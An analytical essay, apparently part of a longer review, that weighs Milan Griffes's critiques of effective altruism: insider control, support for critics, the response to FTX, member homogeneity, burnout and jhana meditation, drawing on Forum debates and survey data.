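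For a full critique, he sent readers to Ben Hoffman's series on GiveWell's advice that Good Ventures only partly fund GiveWell's top charities. Hoffman found this advice strange because Good Ventures planned to give away around ten billion dollars and the charities still had room for more funding. He thought people defending the decision switched between incompatible explanations.

One commenter thought that Karnofsky had simply learned from experience, as people often apply a new idea such as transparency too radically, run into its drawbacks and then retreat to "a healthy moderate application of it". This commenter had felt the disadvantages of being outside the ring, but didn't blame them on a lack of transparency. They were still waiting for concrete suggestions, and thought Griffes would achieve more by interviewing the insiders and publishing the results.

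Both readings fit the four posts, because a sensible retreat and a worrying one would look much the same from outside. Telling them apart would require checking whether outsiders could still learn why a large grant was made and what came of it. Griffes's claim that insiders consulted fewer people is even harder to judge from published essays, since someone can write less in public and still ask many people in private, and the interviews would have been a good way to check it.

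### Insiders and everyone else

Four items on the 2022 list continue this argument. In item 18, according to Leech's copy of the thread, Griffes contrasts "elite EAs housed in well-funded orgs" with "plebeian EAs on the outside". He gave no evidence for the divide, but MacAskill later provided some. He named 17 senior figures, including himself, who had all worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at Effective Ventures, the legal body that housed 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). They were in fairly regular contact, and about 30 senior or core people usually met once a year. MacAskill's account comes close to the membership list that the inner ring post lacked.

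MacAskill drew a very different conclusion. He wrote that nobody runs EA or thinks they are responsible for all of it, and that things mostly happen because someone decides to do them. He suspected that people who joined during the pandemic had met few insiders and so imagined EA as something like a company with an overall plan. He may well be right that there is no plan, but a group can lack formal authority and still control most of the money. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether there was no plan or they just hadn't been told about it.

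Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had been close to the movement, wrote in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that in 2019 somebody leaked her a draft CEA scheme for scoring people who attended EA conferences. The draft deducted points for an IQ of 100, gave low scores to people working on global poverty or climate change, and gave the highest scores to those working on AI or at EA organisations. The person behind the scheme told her that it was eventually dropped. Commenters on the Forum disagreed about how bad this was. One pointed out that charities routinely keep databases of promising supporters, and another answered that these probably don't include guesses about IQ.

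Item 19 is that the worldviews of leading organisations drift because they imitate their neighbours. Griffes later explained that groups tend to copy whoever is around them because it is hard to check ideas against reality. He said the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, was becoming like the Washington think tanks it worked among, to the point that wearing suits started to seem like a good idea. Open Philanthropy dealt with ordinary foundations and was starting to give in more ordinary ways.

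The suits are weak evidence, because people who want to influence officials have good reason to dress like them. The claim about Open Philanthropy is more serious, but the organization's later grants don't fit it very well. Its spending on technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger lists losing the willingness to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics among the dangers of growth, so he at least takes the worry seriously.

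Item 4 comes from Hoffman, who argued that people who seek more responsibility are also seeking more control over others, which makes real cooperation harder. The claim isn't true in general, since somebody who feels responsible for a child drowning in a pond can wade in without controlling anyone. It is more plausible when a good result depends on what many other people do, as it usually does for a large funder.

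In his letter, for example, Berger says he wants his staff to take full responsibility for major problems, like a general manager. But he also warns against the trap of thinking that the funder has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". He thinks a funder can avoid this by staying curious and deferring to what grantees know about their own work. Hoffman would presumably expect funders to fall into the trap eventually, but neither he nor Griffes has shown that they must.

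### Support for critics

In item 22, Griffes wrote that 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy tended to manage their image at the expense of criticism, and that EA gave its internal critics little support. He was sceptical but thought grants from the Future Fund, which no longer existed eight months later, might help.

There is good evidence against what he said about support for critics. At the end of 2021, Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, published a paper criticising how EAs study existential risk. They said that some people had urged them not to publish it for fear of losing funding. MacAskill replied on the Forum that he was sorry to hear this and would be excited to fund in-depth criticism of EA and longtermism. In 2022 the movement ran an essay contest for criticisms of EA.

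Cremer was unimpressed, because she wanted criticism to change decisions. In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office proposing that EA reward people for disagreeing with leaders and for reporting misconduct, publish conflicts of interest, rely less on EA donors and put some grants under democratic control. MacAskill told her that leaders had quite diverse opinions about this. As Cremer tells it, EAs congratulated themselves on the contest and left 253 comments on her paper, but changed nothing important.

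EA may have rejected Cremer's proposal for good reasons, so her failure doesn't prove that the community couldn't listen to her. But she had ended by asking MacAskill's team only to test decentralised grantmaking, and refusing a test is harder to justify. She also received a dozen private messages from EAs, some thanking her for speaking up and others admitting that they had been afraid to. One person wrote that they had criticised the system and "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". Nobody can check an anonymous message, and Cremer and Kemp had said that they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. Even so, people who are afraid of losing grants will keep quiet whether or not the danger is real, and an essay contest does little to reassure them.

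Later in 2023 MacAskill publicly supported some decentralisation. He wanted more large donors and more people with the power to make grants. He planned to leave the board of Effective Ventures UK, and he expected about half of the projects inside Effective Ventures to become independent. This overlaps with what Cremer had asked for, though he did not propose democratic control of grants. The collapse of FTX probably influenced him more than she did.

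### After FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, was one of EA's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. When someone on the Forum asked what EA's leaders should do in the months after FTX collapsed, Griffes answered that they should stop investigating new grants and stop public outreach and other attempts to grow the movement. He also called for something close to a formal truth and reconciliation process, in which those involved would honestly account for what went wrong, and for more "inner work" such as therapy and meditation. He said he was very confident in these recommendations and asked people who disagreed to explain why.

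Griffes had a good case for stopping outreach, because nobody yet knew what new members would be joining. A pause in grants was more questionable, since it would have hurt the people the Future Fund had just left without money. A public reckoning was also difficult while lawyers and investigators were at work. When someone posted that leaders couldn't say much, Griffes corrected this to "deciding not to". A commenter called this a snarky way of disagreeing without an argument. Griffes was right that silence was a choice, but the leaders might have had sound legal reasons for it.

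Two of the five trustees of Effective Ventures, MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, had been close to the Future Fund. The charity recused them from decisions about FTX, but they remained trustees. Griffes asked why it hadn't put them on leave. He was told that trustees can't go on leave because that would conflict with their duties. He replied that suspending those duties during an investigation seemed to be the whole point of leave.

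Griffes also noticed that Claire Zabel sat on the same board while working at Open Philanthropy, which funded CEA, one of the board's projects. Another user replied that large funders often sit on the boards of charities they support. This is true, but a common practice can still create a conflict of interest, and in EA the same few people were repeatedly on both sides of a grant.

In February 2023 Griffes shared Cremer's article on the Forum under the title *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). Jan Kulveit objected to her claim that EAs had "chosen ignorance". He wrote that finding things out takes effort and that sensible people ignore most information. He added that professional investors such as Sequoia and SoftBank had billions at stake and had missed the fraud, so it was odd to expect EAs to do better.

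Griffes replied that those investors were competing for deals in a very hot market and couldn't look too closely without losing them, while EAs mostly dealt with FTX as a source of donations. Prominent EAs had mentored Bankman-Fried and helped FTX grow over many years, so they knew its staff far better than an investor could after a few months. He added that the whole EA project is based on the assumption that EAs can work things out better than established institutions.

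Kulveit answered that Sequoia had more time than the typical grant recipient and far more skill at judging a company's finances. He also accused Griffes of changing the subject, because Cremer had been writing about ordinary EAs at a Halloween party. Griffes accepted that they were talking about different groups and said that most of his criticism was for the people who had mentored Bankman-Fried, though he didn't know "who knew what when".

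Given that distinction, both arguments hold up reasonably well. An ordinary grant recipient had no way to audit FTX. No one in the exchange could show that Bankman-Fried's mentors had access to the accounts either, but the mentors had years to judge his character. Cremer's story supports the claim that they were close to him. In 2018 a senior EA encouraged her to consider trading cryptocurrency for the movement, and she flew to Oxford to meet Bankman-Fried with other candidates handpicked by a central figure in EA.

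Lukas Gloor liked Griffes's point about the investors but thought the remark about established institutions was a bit snarky. Griffes replied that snark doesn't reduce quality and that "we come from a long lineage of it". Gloor then objected that the remark had no substance, because longtermists try to do what those institutions neglect and don't claim to do the institutions' own work better. Griffes didn't answer this in the thread.

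### Whether EA would tolerate a rival

FTX also revived an argument about EA's central organisations. The Forum post *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* complained that the Effective Ventures board could influence many projects that looked independent. Its author first thought the founders had designed this to control EA's strategy, then corrected the post to say that the projects shared a structure to save on administration and oversight.

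In a related discussion, someone told Griffes that nobody would try to stop a new organisation with the same goals as CEA or Giving What We Can. Griffes agreed that nobody would sue, but predicted that people would discourage the founders privately, keep them out of coordinating groups on Slack and publish arguments for folding the project into the existing movement.

A commenter called ludwigbald offered Probably Good as a counterexample to Griffes's model. It gives career advice, as 80,000 Hours does, and the community broadly supports it. Griffes called the example reasonable, but noted that Probably Good aimed at a different audience and had consulted 80,000 Hours about how to set itself up. MacAskill later wrote that its founders had thought 80,000 Hours was lacking in important ways, and that 80,000 Hours had encouraged them anyway. He gave the Global Challenges Project as another example,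 since its founders thought CEA was doing a poor job with some student groups.

These cases count against Griffes, although projects that gave up after a discouraging conversation would never appear on such a list. Both new organisations also got money from Open Philanthropy, which shows that EA's largest funder will pay for competition among the groups it supports, but not how it would treat a competitor of its own.

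### Deference

Griffes's remarks about insiders imply an argument about deference, the habit of adopting trusted people's conclusions instead of working them out oneself, though he never made a sustained one. If the people who allocate the money publish fewer of their reasons, anyone who adopts their conclusions has less to check them against. If those people also consult fewer outsiders, they are less likely to hear about a mistake before others copy it.

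Griffes was still willing to trust that an expert knew better, as long as they showed him why. During the exchange about recusals, he told the person answering him that they had "certainly thought about this more than I have" and asked how they were thinking about it.

It was Cremer who criticised deference directly. She wrote that young EAs often defer to senior ones out of modesty or a fear of sounding stupid, and assume the leaders must have thought through the details. MacAskill, one of those leaders, warned that this kind of assumption is often wrong, especially when people use it to explain why nobody is doing something.

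## What did he say about homogeneity, burnout and emotional health?

Griffes thought that EA attracts people who are psychologically alike, that it burns many of them out, and that much better mental health would lower existential risk. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. If EAs turned out to be unusually anxious, for example, EA might have made them anxious, or anxious people might have joined it.

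### Who joins

In item 20 Griffes called the psychological similarity of EA's members "curious and perhaps concerning", presumably because ideas that suit one kind of mind may not spread to others. In item 21 he wrote that the rationality community attracts the "walking wounded", people who arrive already in psychological trouble, and that this is a severe adverse selection problem. In insurance, where the term comes from, people who expect to fall ill have the most reason to buy health cover, so an insurer that can't identify them ends up with costlier customers than it planned for. Similarly, a community that offers to improve your thinking may appeal most to people who are struggling mentally, and then have to rely on them for difficult work.

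EAs are alike in some ways. Of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey, about 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent leaned left, while under 5 per cent leaned right. Almost 80 per cent of those who named a university had attended one of the top 200.

The evidence on personality is weaker. In 2018 about 1,500 EAs answered a short test of the "Big Five" traits, with two questions for each. On extraversion they averaged 3.74 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.63. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of members were below 2.1 or above 5.4, so the movement had many introverts and a fair number of extraverts. The analysts compared EAs' average scores with other people's, but item 20 is about how much members differ from one another. The clearest difference between EAs and others was in need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking.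 EAs scored well above American and British samples, as one would expect in a movement that recruits through reading groups.

Griffes made his "walking wounded" claim about rationalists, and the evidence counts against extending it to EA. Men in EA scored lower than other men on neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset. For men in their twenties, the gap was about 0.39 standard deviations, which would make the average EA man in that group calmer than about 65 per cent of men his age. A smaller survey of 250 EAs in 2024 found more neuroticism than this, but it used different questions and may have reached different people. These figures don't test Griffes's claim about rationalists.

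In a 2018 survey on mental health, 71 per cent of the 303 respondents had a diagnosed mental disorder or suspected they had one. This seems to support him, but people with such problems have more reason to answer a mental health survey, and the survey's analyst couldn't tell whether they were over-represented in EA or only among the respondents.

### Why so few children?

Griffes raised another possible peculiarity of EAs in *Why do so few EAs and Rationalists have children?* (2021). He knew many people in both communities, but only a handful had decided to have children. He doubted that age fully explained this because he knew plenty of people in their thirties and forties.

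Age probably explains much of this, though. Davidmanheim, a commenter, pointed out that EAs are young and that rich Westerners have children late. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 82 per cent of the 2,166 respondents were 34 or younger. Davidmanheim also cited a survey of *Slate Star Codex* readers, whose average age was 33. Nearly a quarter of them had children, as did more than half of those over 40. Somebody replied that about 85 per cent of American women over 40 have had a child. Blog readers are a poor substitute for EAs, and Buck, another commenter, wanted a comparison with people of similar age, education, income and religiosity. Nobody in the thread had one, so it is still unclear how unusual EAs are.

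Other commenters mentioned the cost of housing and childcare, the time a child would take from their careers, and the belief that they could do more good in other ways. Some didn't want children. Griffes suspected that people often used cost as an excuse.

A year later he included falling fertility as item 14 on his list, a concern for both the world and EA's long-run health. In the 2021 thread he had already compared EA with the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that now has two elderly members. JoelMcGuire described a simple model of a world containing only EAs and egoists. If each side is equally good at converting the other and EAs have fewer children, the egoists' values eventually win.

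Cullen replied that winning over an adult currently costs far less than raising a child, who might not become an EA anyway. EAs could change their approach if winning over adults became expensive. Michael St Jules, who had run a university group, thought that starting one could produce at least one fairly dedicated EA a year with perhaps 5 to 10 hours of work a week.

Cullen's answer is convincing for the next few decades, because the median EA got involved at 24 and a child born in 2021 won't reach that age until 2045. Recruitment matters much sooner. The average age of respondents to the EA Survey rose from 27 in 2014 to 32 in 2024, and the number of respondents fell by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, although some of that drop may just be members skipping the survey.

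### Burnout

In item 13 Griffes wrote that burnout and the lack of robust community institutions were severe problems with large knock-on effects. He didn't list the effects, but when an experienced person burns out, for example, colleagues lose that person's knowledge and have to take over the work. In item 17 he called for much more investment in help with psychological crises and in institutions "further up the stack", by which he probably meant ones that help people before they reach a crisis.

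Tyler Alterman, who used to build the movement full time, described in detail how EA can burn someone out in *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (Alterman, 2022). He wrote that he spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying on mattresses and living on unemployment payments. He blamed the philosophical mistake of treating love, dance and art as less important than doing good, which meant he could justify them only as ways to stay productive. Anyone who thinks like this has to justify every free evening when other people are in far greater need.

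Alterman now thinks that these other ends matter in themselves, and that a community should help its members pursue all of them. He compared this to survival in the wilderness, where a person alone must choose between finding food and building a shelter, but a tribe can do both. A reader called Ronja recognised the story and remembered EAs asking why anyone would study anthropology purely out of interest.

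Another reader, Brad, thought Alterman's earlier view had been right. Brad held that your own joys count no more than anyone else's, and that you may put them first only as much as you need to keep helping. Alterman replied that he had found no sound philosophical reason to rank his other ends lower. He admitted to a different reader that some ends have to wait in an emergency, and said he was still working out what this means in a world that always has emergencies. When a commenter asked about the gut illness he had suffered in those years, he said his burnout and depression had begun about nine months before it.

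Griffes wrote that he agreed overall with Tyler Alterman's outlook and that many aspects of Alterman's story resonated with his own. Neither man had rejected EA altogether. Alterman said he still shared its broad philosophy but objected to many of its cultural tendencies.

Victor, a Forum user writing from a mental health background, argued more generally in *EA is bad for mental health* that introductory EA material holds up maximisation as an ideal, and that people who can't live up to it feel ashamed and eventually burn out. In the best reply, a commenter said that trying to do the most good with every decision in your life is hopeless, but that trying to do the most good with the money you have decided to give away is sensible. The commenter said that EA asks only for the second, which is why its usual standard is to donate 10 per cent of income.

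Others answered that the 10 per cent standard protects people from guilt about money but not about their careers, which they can't divide into tenths. They added that the logic of maximising applies to your whole life. This seems right. EA's official advice is moderate, but a serious nineteen-year-old can follow the argument further and conclude that they should devote their whole life to doing good.

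The same ideas can also help people. One commenter used to be "a crying wreck" about the suffering in the world, and said EA had given them permission to choose a few battles and refuse the rest.

### Has EA helped or harmed its members?

The 2022 EA Survey, which had more than 3,200 respondents, asked whether EA had changed their mental health. Sleegers and Moss (2023) report in *EA Survey 2022* that 36.8 per cent said it had improved, 36.0 per cent that it had stayed about the same and 16.4 per cent that it had got worse. The most involved members were more likely than others to report a change in either direction.

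The people EA hurt most may have left before the survey. For EA to have harmed as many people as it helped, there would have to be one missing person whom it had harmed for every five respondents, and no missing people whom it had helped. That is a lot of people, but it is possible for a movement that has existed for over a decade. Catherine Low, who works on CEA's community health team, gave a reason to doubt that so many harmed people had left. If many people struggled for a few years and then left, the long-standing members who remained should report the best effects, but newcomers reported slightly better ones.

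In *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, Wise, Low and Darnell (2025) concluded that the evidence "lightly points" towards EA being good or neutral for most people who engage with it, but acknowledged that they knew of no comparison between EAs and similar people outside the movement. In the comments, Lorenzo Buonanno doubted that people can judge such effects, since most smokers probably think smoking is good or neutral for their mental health.

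A count of anxious or exhausted members would be even less informative, because it would reflect who joins and stays as well as any harm EA does. Air traffic controllers might score as calm because the job screens out anxious people, even if the work makes them more anxious. To find out how EA affects its members, researchers would have to measure people before they join, follow them for years, including those who leave, and compare them with similar people who never joined. Low said in June 2025 that EA Funds had paid Rethink Priorities for work that might provide information about those who leave.

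So EA does seem to harm a substantial minority, but Griffes's claim about large knock-on effects remains untested.

### The help available

Item 17 has better evidence. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* covers 352 members, nearly all of whom were already struggling, so it can't show how common problems are. Almost half of those who answered the relevant question wanted support with burnout. Forty-five per cent said they weren't getting the care they needed, and 38 per cent said they were. Most said money and stigma did little to stop them getting care, but finding useful information was a common obstacle. EA already had a service for this, the Mental Health Navigator, but 73 per cent had never heard of it.

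More help with mental health is available now. Rethink Wellbeing runs peer-led programmes based on established therapies, CEA's community health team helps with some cases, and 80,000 Hours advises readers of its career guide to deal with poor mental health first. One commenter told Victor that the Forum had over 270 posts on self-care and wellbeing. EA can clearly hear this kind of feedback, though it may still spend too little on addressing it.

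Victor proposed hiring four therapists for a total of $400,000 a year, enough to give 345 people eight sessions each at about $1,160 per person. For somebody who earns $60,000, therapy would pay for itself if it made a year's work 2 per cent more valuable. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be reasonable for the movement to try this.

### From better minds to lower risk

Item 2 is much more ambitious. Griffes claimed that mental health gains "far above baseline" would be an important way to reduce existential risk, because people would make better decisions. The argument needs four steps:

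1. Some practice can make people's mental health far better than normal.
2. The people whose decisions affect existential risk take it up.
3. They make better decisions as a result.
4. Those decisions lower the risk by more than the same effort would elsewhere.

The third step is the weakest. Treating depression probably helps people make better decisions, since it is hard to think clearly when you can barely get out of bed. But it doesn't follow that someone who is already well would decide better if they were blissful, and great contentment might make them less alert to danger. In a later comment, Griffes described the goal as getting people above baseline in their "ability to coordinate and see clearly". This makes the third step almost true by definition, but then he needs a practice that improves judgement, which is harder to find than one that improves mood. He thought CFAR had the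 right goal but an approach that was "obviously lacking".

The fourth step is doubtful too. The head of an AI company may see the dangers clearly and still think that stopping would only let a rival win.

Item 2 also fits awkwardly with Alterman's account, because Griffes values mental health there as a way to prevent catastrophe, and Alterman's trouble began when he valued everything as a means to doing good. Griffes's view moved closer to Alterman's after FTX collapsed, when the "inner work" he recommended also included time in nature and "Aristotelian leisure", especially working with one's hands. These activities may be good for people, but an audit would have been a more direct way to discover fraud.

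His most developed remedy was jhana meditation, which he and Sandra Sobanska proposed in a 2022 entry to an Open Philanthropy contest. The meditator concentrates on one object, such as the breath, until the outside world and the inner voice fade and joy becomes intense. Manuals describe eight distinct states. Some people reach one within hours and others take far longer, so Griffes and Sobanska hoped research would show how to teach everyone quickly. Meditation could spread cheaply, whereas every extra hour of therapy requires a therapist. They named five researchers who could use more money, for projects costing from $50,000 to $25 million.

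At the time, only one published study had used fMRI brain scans to examine jhana. It found that brain activity changed when a meditator reported moving from one state to another. This is some evidence that the states are real, but it doesn't show that they bring lasting benefits. Griffes and Sobanska acknowledged this and listed possible harms, including addiction. They also wrote that with more time they would have developed the argument that greater wellbeing leads to better decisions, the step that item 2 most needs. The top prize went to an essay on pesticides and other substances that damage the nervous system, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cause Exploration Prizes* (2022).

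A company called Jhourney has since taught jhana at retreats. About 66 per cent of participants said they had experienced a jhana, and about 60 per cent of those called it the best thing to happen to them in at least six months. A commenter on *Speedrunning on demand bliss for improved productivity*, a Forum post about the retreats, doubted that 40 per cent of participants had a transformative experience that permanently improved their lives. Even if they did, the figures describe how people felt. To test item 2, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a retreat or an ordinary holiday, then compare the accuracy of the two groups' forecasts six months later.
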